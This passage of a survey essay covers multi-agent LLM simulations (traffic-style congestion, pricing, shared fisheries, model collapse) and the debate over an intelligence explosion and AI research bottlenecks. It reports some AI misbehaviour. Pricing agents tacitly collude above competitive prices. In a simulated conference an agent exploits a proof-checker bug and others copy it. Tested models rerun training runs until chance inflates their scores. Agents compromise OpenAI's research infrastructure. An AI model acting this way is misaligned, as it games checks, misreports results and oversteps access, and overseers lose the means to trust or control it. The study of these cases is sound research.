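
Johnson compares five levels of sophistication, calculating the overload rates for the lowest two and measuring the others over 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity.

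| Level | Population | Overload when room is scarce | Overload when room is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical agents that flip a coin weighted to C/7 | Lowest | Higher than levels 4 and 5 |
| 2 | Identical models with dispositions that adapt | Highest | Higher than levels 4 and 5 |
| 3 | Different models that follow their forecasts | Between levels 1 and 5 | Higher than levels 4 and 5 |
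| 4 | Different models with dispositions that adapt | High | Near zero |
| 5 | Like level 4, but agents also form groups with similar agents | High, but below level 4 | Near zero, but usually above level 4 |

The ranking reverses when capacity is about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, letting them form groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 percent of the agents, and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 percent.

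Johnson attributes swings in demand to agents acting together. At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent acting alone. The possible swing grows with the sum of the squares of the group sizes, which is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 for this split and 49 for a single group of seven. A group of three is too large when there is room for two agents but fits easily when there is room for five.

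The title claims more than the experiment supports. Levels 3 to 5 do not make the language models more intelligent, and at level 4 an agent adapts by changing its disposition by small random amounts. The coin at level 1 is not crude either, because weighting it correctly requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents. With that weighting, the average number of agents that try equals the capacity, so when there is room for six of seven agents, they overload the resource 34 percent of the time. Level 5 has fewer overloads in that case partly because only three or four agents try on average, which leaves two or three places empty.

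Johnson also reports that some individuals benefit from the chaos. When the resource had room for only one agent, it overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds at level 5, yet followers won 84.2 percent of the time. The resource was usable in at most 8.5 percent of rounds, so nearly all of those wins were points for holding back, and a car that wins by holding back is still not charged.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), a companion study, varied the models. Four agents competed for two places. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. If each agent decided by flipping a fair coin, the rate would be 31.25 percent, but coin flips don't take the points into account. If each agent instead chose the probability of trying that was best for it given what the others did, each would try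 about 65 percent of the time and the resource would overload in about 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested play would predict, and only the larger ones did worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness. Personality had a large effect in another set of runs, with three agents and one place, where overload ranged from 25 percent for cautious agents to 89 percent for optimists.

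### Pricing

Sellers that set prices repeatedly face a similar problem, because the best price depends on what the rival will do next. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers of similar products that each used Q-learning to set prices. Each item cost 1 to make. If each seller picks the best price for a single round given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, while one company that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. The programs' profits typically ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. They had learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return gradually to the higher price. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, during which a real firm would have lost a lot of money.

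Language models don't need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds and told it to maximize long-run profit. Prices rose above 1.47 with both prompts they compared. Agents whose prompt repeated the importance of profit sometimes charged more than 1.92 and earned close to the monopoly profit. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. An updated version of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

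Fish and colleagues looked for a cause by rewinding finished runs and replacing an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that expectations about a rival's reaction help keep prices up.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where high prices should be harder to sustain. The products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. On a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest allowed price, most markets of older learning programs ended near 0, though two copies of one program, UCB, stayed at 0.93.

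The result for language models depended on what information they received. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, drove prices down towards cost. Separate tests used the easier market with differentiated products, and there, hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices more than any other single change. Agents that saw full histories and the rival's prices discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, compared with 3 to 6 percent for agents that saw summaries without those prices.

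These agents can make the market simpler or more complicated for a seller. A language model competed against a program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every missed sale. The model matched each step until both reached the highest price in round 21, and they stayed there. But when Bichler and colleagues paired language models that received different information, one could hold a high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first then sometimes cut its price briefly to win back customers before returning to its high price. A new seller in that market would have to learn this cycle as well as the price.

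They also measured the advantage of having the better agent. The models that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of total profit over 2,000 rounds against four older programs, mostly by undercutting the programs while they were still learning. This advantage fell when the other side adapted faster, as it does for the trader whose rivals buy the same software. In one run, a program that could work out what every possible price would have earned took 71 percent of the profit against a language model.

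Agents can also avoid competing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the products among themselves.

### Fisheries, reserves and public goods

Agents that share a renewable resource can damage the environment they all depend on. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit, so the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely. The agents choose their catches privately and then talk. The simulation also has mathematically equivalent versions with sheep and with pollution. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs, and most models never did.

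When a greedy newcomer who did not know the group's habits joined four established agents, the survival rate fell from eight runs in 15 to five (33.3 percent). With so few runs, the exact size of the effect means little. In some runs, the established agents talked the newcomer into taking less.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a version where agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table gives the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving.

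| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for all | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks until there is barely enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks until it cannot feed all five | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain with plentiful fish may be due to chance, because Rehm made six comparisons. In the poorest fishery, survival rose to 27.5 percent either when the agents reasoned at length before proposing and voting or when the group started with savings. Laws also gave the agents something new to understand. In a controlled replay, a law that expelled a member passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the member, and 55 percent of the time when the same expulsion would happen only in a later round. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference.

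Scarcity also determined the outcome in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model drew on a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. If the reserve holds 100 units and its growth rate is 0.4, it gains 10 units a round at 50 but only 6.4 at 20, so overuse now reduces what is available later. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no greater than the fastest refill rate, and drained it when demand was 10 or 20 percent higher. By the paper's calculations, even selfish agents would have preserved it if they gave enough weight to the future. People often manage shared resources by talking and watching one another's use, but these agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

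It is unclear whether more capable agents do better in these games. In GovSim, only some of the larger models succeeded, and longer reasoning helped in Rehm's poorest fishery. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in public goods games, where each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, some of which answered questions about sustainable use almost perfectly but still exhausted the resource early. A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), one model's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell from 99 percent when it remembered one round to 25 percent when it remembered 80, while three other models almost always cooperated however many rounds they remembered.

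Group size had a large effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Three models wrote thousands of strategies, instructed either to be selfish or to help the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude had earned others more. The table shows the welfare the population eventually reached, from 0 percent (the worst possible total) to 100 percent (the best).

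| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Some of this decline comes from the rules. In the public fund game, each dollar a player contributes returns 50 cents to that player in a group of four but only about 3 cents in a group of 64, so players in larger groups have more reason to be selfish. The decline also does not mean that the larger groups were harder to understand, because when nearly everyone keeps their money in every round, a player can predict the others almost perfectly and still do badly.

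### When AI output makes the world less varied

AI systems also add text and images to the world that people and later AI systems learn from. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set, trained the next model only on that, and repeated the process. The later models became worse at predicting real text. When given a passage about medieval church architecture to continue, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

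Rare things disappear first in this process, which the researchers call model collapse. If a phrase accounts for one in 1,000 phrases in a text, a random sample of 1,000 phrases has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the phrase may never produce it, and then no later generation can learn it. Collapse was much milder when the researchers kept 10 percent of the original data in every generation.

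Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that the outcome depends on whether new data replace the old or join them. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If all earlier data stay, the output of generation i is only about 1/i of the total and adds about 1/i² as much error, so the total error is at most

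$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times that of the first generation. Their experiments with language models, images and molecules had the same pattern. The real internet is closer to the second case, because old text mostly stays available when AI systems add more. Total collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep the real data, but this does not guarantee that new text will be as varied as old text.

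Writing experiments suggest that a shared environment will be less varied when AI systems are added to it. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model trained further on human feedback. Only the further-trained model made the essays more alike, mainly because of the text it contributed. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers of very short stories ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these stories higher on average, which gave each writer a reason to accept the help, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI ideas. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like that of Americans.

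Using different models may not restore the variety. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such similarity affects teamwork by having two copies of a model collect coloured balls without communicating. An agent that tried to predict its partner's choice was right more than 90 percent of the time when both had to choose the same ball, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to choose different balls. Accuracy fell because each copy changed its plan in response to the same prediction.

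Similar agents can therefore predict each other easily when they want to match, but not when they need to differ. A shared procedure can solve this. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour from the scene and then take the part for its assigned role. Across all their tasks with targets to share or divide, success rose from 71.1 percent with mutual prediction to 99.6 percent with this procedure.

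### How far the simulations carry over

Adding agents made these environments harder to predict when each agent gained by doing something the others did not expect, or when agents with different information kept reacting to one another. The environments became simpler when agents settled on one price, followed a common procedure or learned from the same output. The number and ability of the agents mattered less than what they could see and what they were rewarded for. This fits the theory of adapting agents, in which performative prediction and the self-undermining property both depend on how other agents respond.

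Simulations with only AI agents probably understate how complicated a world with people in it would be. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people on a network played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. From nine models, they chose the one whose average cooperation was closest to the people's. On a regular grid, the people cooperated 37 percent of the time and the agents 29 percent, but the standard deviation between individuals was 0.170 for people and 0.069 for agents. The agents also reacted differently from people to their neighbours' choices, so agents can behave differently from people even when their average cooperation is similar.

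Another reason not to apply these numbers outside the experiments is that small changes in wording can change the results greatly. In one of Rehm's tests, adding a single sentence raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Most of these games also lack the people and companies that would respond in practice: customers who leave, new competitors, regulators and engineers. Many use small or older models.

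A finding is more likely to carry over if its cause exists outside the simulation. Many online sellers can see each other's prices and have reason to fear a price war, so the pricing results are worth taking seriously, and researchers can test them against data from real markets. There is a less obvious real-world counterpart to seven devices that each follow or go against a small language model's guess about the next number in a list.

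## The record of AI progress: thinking, experiments and institutions as bottlenecks

Games between simulated agents leave out the laboratories, companies and governments that real research depends on. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, focused on these in his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and machines soon far surpass human intelligence. Chollet argued that this will not happen because intelligence depends on the situation it operates in, and that "our environment, not our brain" is the present bottleneck.

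Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. We can now check parts of both arguments against nine years of AI progress.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no general intelligence, only specialized intelligence. An octopus's brain is suited to an octopus's life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

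Yudkowsky replied that the average includes worlds in which the past has no bearing on the future, and nobody lives in such a world. Some methods are more general than others in a world with regularities. Consider a forecaster who always gives a 73 percent chance of heads. This is the best possible forecast for a coin with exactly that bias and a bad one for most other coins. Laplace's rule of succession instead starts from no knowledge of the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives

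$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After a few hundred flips, Laplace's rule predicts the specialist's own coin about as well as the specialist does, and it also works on any other coin. A person is more general still, and would notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while the rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than people.

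Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on upbringing. He noted that children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known fewer than 5,000 words and met few intellectual challenges. Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot. People learn Go from teachers and centuries of recorded games, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself.

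Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all much alike. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. The careers of geniuses therefore show little about what a brain that much larger or faster could do, just as the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket does not show that people can't build one.

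Chollet also argued that no individual can build an AI system. Civilisation does it, with billions of brains, books and computers, so a machine slightly smarter than one person could not do it alone. Yudkowsky objected that people combine their abilities inefficiently. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against thousands of opponents who had a forum for discussion and four strong players to lead them.

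Chollet's main evidence was the history of science, which resembles a self-improving AI because discoveries provide tools for making more. In the podcast clip *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. According to the essay, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although far more people worked on it. Researchers now need longer training, work in narrower fields and have more colleagues to keep up with.

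Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to slow down a single unified agent. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. Economic growth is hard to compare with Chollet's count of important discoveries, because importance is a matter of judgment and an economy can grow by using old discoveries more widely.

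| Position in 2017 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Chollet: AI systems are narrow specialists, like every other intelligence | General models now prove theorems, write software and design proteins, though with uneven skill |
| Chollet: AI will grow out of civilisation's knowledge and many people's work | This has held up. Language models learn from human writing, and large companies build them |
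| Chollet: superhuman AI would take centuries and could not design its own successors | The timescale looks far too long, and AI systems already do part of the work of AI research |
| Yudkowsky: AI might solve protein folding, then build whatever biology it wants | AlphaFold 2 predicted structures accurately, but no AI system can build arbitrary organisms |
| Yudkowsky: AI might learn to reason without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go | The leading systems first learn from human text, then improve through practice |
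| Yudkowsky: one agent might outdo civilisation at building AI | No system has come close |

Yudkowsky predicted more accurately than Chollet how capable machines would become, though Chollet better predicted how they would gain those capabilities. Their records don't settle whether the environment is the bottleneck, because both expected powerful AI eventually.

Chollet has since made a different claim, quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which brings little benefit once the ball is nearly round. He adds that smart people are not quite at the optimum and that machines will also have faster processing and perfect recall. This claim is about the benefit of greater intelligence, so it could hold even if nothing limited the pace of research.

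### How much faster thinking can help

In his reply, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary access to computers, AI might progress only 50 times faster, because the researchers would spend much of their time waiting for the computers.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 are thinking and 30 are waiting for experiments. An AI system that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 37 days. One that needs no time to think at all still takes 30 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 100/30, or about 3.3. If w is the share of time spent waiting and s is how much faster the thinking becomes, then

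$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point about parallel computers in 1967.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

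Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that waiting takes only about 2 percent of the time. He thought the faster researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. Chollet's claim that faster brains would change little implies that waiting takes up most of the time. Much of their disagreement is about how much of the time goes to waiting and whether researchers can reduce it.

The formula treats w as fixed, so it sometimes underestimates the possible speed-up. A researcher who chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many can cut the 30 days to 15, which raises the maximum speed-up from 3.3 to 6.7. The formula also measures how long one project takes rather than how much a field produces. A laboratory with enough equipment can run a hundred projects at once and get a hundred results a month, although each project still takes 30 days.

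Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models the number of experiments directly. An agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis from a pool and tests it. With probability β, its intelligence, it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the pool is productive, its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

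$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Suppose a superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and an ordinary one has β = 0.1. If half the hypotheses in the pool are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 95 and 55 percent, so the superintelligent agent is 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is productive, the chances are 90.1 and 10.9 percent, and it is 8.3 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

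In simulations where nine in ten hypotheses were certain to be useless, a perfect agent with β = 1 needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took 100. It ran about nine tests in both cases, because even an agent that never picks a bad hypothesis has to confirm the good ones. Extra intelligence reduces the number of wasted tests, and once there are none left, the time needed depends on how long each test takes.

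The ceiling of 9 follows from the model's definition of intelligence. An agent with β = 0.1 makes the best choice a tenth of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. If human scientists are much worse than that at choosing experiments, a machine's advantage could be much larger. In the model, an agent can also test only one hypothesis at a time and gains no knowledge from reasoning alone. But a clever experiment can rule out many hypotheses at once, as a blood test can check for several diseases. Luuk's floor is more convincing than the ceiling, since claims about the physical world need some physical test, but nine is not a realistic estimate of how many tests they need.

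### What research has to wait for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained the waiting more fully in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much one more worker adds to output when land and machinery stay the same, and Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. In an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

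*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive web page based on the essay, lists five limiting factors. Experiments take time. Some problems need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex to predict. People may resist a change, or the work may need their participation. Physical laws make some things impossible. Slow experiments and reluctant people mainly slow progress, while missing data and unpredictable systems reduce the benefit of more intelligence, at least until someone finds another source of data.

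Even so, Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. By the arithmetic above, this is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most a tenth of the time biology now takes. That seems low for a field where mouse studies last months and clinical trials last years. The prediction depends on AI systems finding ways to use fewer or quicker experiments, and Amodei expects intelligence to work around the other factors over time.

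Amodei's list concerns science in general. Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks for AI development itself, each with possible remedies. The middle column below, added here, sorts the bottlenecks by whether they lie in the technology, the physical world or society.

| Bottleneck | Kind | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Technological | Simulations, self-play and data that AI systems generate |
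| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Physical and social | More efficient AI, income from its use, more construction |
| Today's kind of neural network is not enough | Technological | New designs, perhaps with help from AI |
| Research gets harder | Technological and physical | AI researchers that choose better experiments |
| AI systems cannot form new concepts | Technological and physical | Learning by acting in the world, or working in large groups |
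| Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough to improve it | Technological | AI systems that help to write and mark tests |
| People decide to slow down | Social | Economic and military competition |

Only part of this list concerns the world outside the AI system. If developers found a better network design, design would no longer be a bottleneck, but they would still need electricity and permission to build.

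Genewein and colleagues make their strongest reply to Chollet on the difficulty of research. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that maintaining the historical growth in chip density takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with AI systems that can do research could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computers away from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, after about 15 months the company could run that many without taking computers away from other work. Genewein and colleagues limit this argument to the thinking part of research, because the additional researchers would still need to run experiments.

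Experiments matter most for forming new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a language model that learned only from writing about science before Newton. They doubt that it could have worked out general relativity, because it would have lacked calculus and the concept of gravitation. They therefore suggest that empirical science could determine how fast AI advances. This is only a thought experiment, and a human scholar with the same library would fail too, so it is better evidence that observations are needed than that machines have a special weakness.

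Deliberate slowdowns have already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the service it used for training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks is a small delay over a year, but a lack of ideas or chips did not cause it.

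### Mathematics: no laboratory and a quick check

Mathematicians almost never have to wait for a physical process, like cell division, to test their work. If they write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem. It proved that a smooth outside force can make the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. If every agent worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years of running continuously. People would struggle to divide one proof among 10,000 mathematicians, which supports Yudkowsky's remark about how poorly human groups combine.

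The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says it had not seen this work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea, and the 88 hours cover less of the discovery. Even so, turning an approach into a complete proof that quickly would be extraordinary.

Genewein and colleagues also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. In software, where a computer can also check the work by running tests, they cite a 500,000-line program that was translated into another programming language in less than two weeks.

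Quick checking helps only if the checker works. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents then reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheaters or alert the people running the experiment. Agents that make thousands of attempts an hour can find a small flaw in the checker more easily than they can find a proof.

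### Protein design: fast ideas and slower tests

A computer can design a protein, but only a laboratory can establish whether it works. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind (stick) to a chosen target molecule. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, though specialised biology models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

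The mathematical agents also failed many times, but they discarded those failures with almost no effort, so a success rate of 11 percent is better than it sounds beside a proven theorem. At that rate, a biologist who tests 20 designs has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds, if the designs succeed or fail independently.

| Share of designs that bind | Designs needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one success |
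|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 11% | 20 |
| 50% | 4 |

Better designs reduce the amount of laboratory work, but not the time each test takes. If the laboratory can test all the designs together, testing 20 takes about as many days as testing four. Better designs save time by making it less likely that every design fails and another round is needed. A medicine must also do more than bind to its target. It must be safe, reach the right part of the body and pass clinical trials, which would take time even if an AI system designed a perfect drug in a minute.

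The OpenAI result does not show how much faster protein research as a whole has become. To measure that, someone would have to compare similar projects with and without the models, from the first idea to a useful protein.

### AI research: quick experiments and uneven researchers

AI research lies between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, but large ones take weeks and use a lot of expensive hardware. An intelligence explosion would have to begin in this field.

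The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

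METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions.

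This is evidence against Chollet's expectation of a steady pace, at least in one field, but it doesn't show how much of the work is unavoidable waiting. If AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have produced a speed-up of about 1.7 by itself. Under Amdahl's law, AI could have done this by making 42 percent of the work instantaneous and leaving the rest unchanged, in which case speeding up that 42 percent can't bring any further gains. It could also have made every part of the work 1.7 times as fast, in which case much larger gains may still be possible.

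OpenAI's figures by type of task help show where the work is still slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. For harder tasks, which would take a person four to eight hours, Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful ones between January and July.

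A computer can run inference code and measure its speed within minutes, yet the agents usually failed at this work. This suggests that easy checking does not explain everything. The obstacle was mainly the agents' own ability, which is a technological limit.

Agents do even less well when they have to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed down training and leaving out improvements from outside the task. Claude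 Fable 5 found nothing useful.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. Someone then had to check everything they submitted. This checking is the evaluation bottleneck in Genewein and colleagues' list, and it can use up some of the time that AI saves.

Newer models probably had the published method in their training data, but they still didn't fully match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. But they tested only one discovery, and they say progress has been exceptionally fast. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate Epoch AI test of six models on tasks from the group's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

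These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because an assistant that can't run a project can still save its users a lot of time on parts of one. The METR estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for and to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that the abilities AI research needs are also becoming harder to measure.

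### Why organisations may set the pace

Even a finished discovery changes little until people use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks where results can be clearly checked and what it can do on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

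Suppose an AI system reads a hospital scan in a second instead of ten minutes, but the patient then waits three weeks for an appointment. Treatment begins no sooner. To benefit from the faster reading, the hospital would have to change its schedules, staffing and rules about who may approve a treatment. Similarly, replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor brought only modest gains. The larger gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt factories around many small motors.

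Luuk's simulations suggest that such delays matter more as agents improve. With quick tests, the superintelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When ten steps required a slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting for approval. Luuk regards this slowing effect as a reason to keep approvals for dangerous actions.

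Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strong for hospitals, schools and courts, where mistakes are serious and many people have a say. It is weaker for mathematics and AI companies, because other agents can build on a proof without waiting for approval, and an AI company can change its own methods within weeks.

### How AI could remove the bottlenecks

Those who expect faster change reply that an intelligent agent treats a bottleneck as one more problem to solve. Yudkowsky made this point about the world economy, which kept growing because people found ways around shortages. AI systems could do the same for experiments by replacing them with simulations, running more of them, or choosing them better.

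AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case of computation replacing experiments. Biologists used to spend months or years determining the structure of a single protein in the laboratory, and a computer can now predict many structures in minutes. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, so past experiments made many later ones unnecessary. The approach works less well for systems with few measurements and no precise simulation, such as new organisms.

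Robots can increase the number of experiments a laboratory runs. A laboratory whose staff work 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128. If robots ran it day and night, it would carry out 4.2 times as many experiments with the same equipment, even if no step became faster. But many human cells divide only about once a day, so ten doublings would still take about ten days. And a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of success, which can be misleading.

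Institutions can change too. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for management layers. They also cite the argument that firms and states that adopt powerful technologies tend to displace those that don't. A new company without old procedures could use AI fully while its older rivals were still reorganising. New companies are less likely to have this advantage where the law requires the old procedures, as it does with drug approval.

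### Whether this is a limit on pace, a lag or a ceiling

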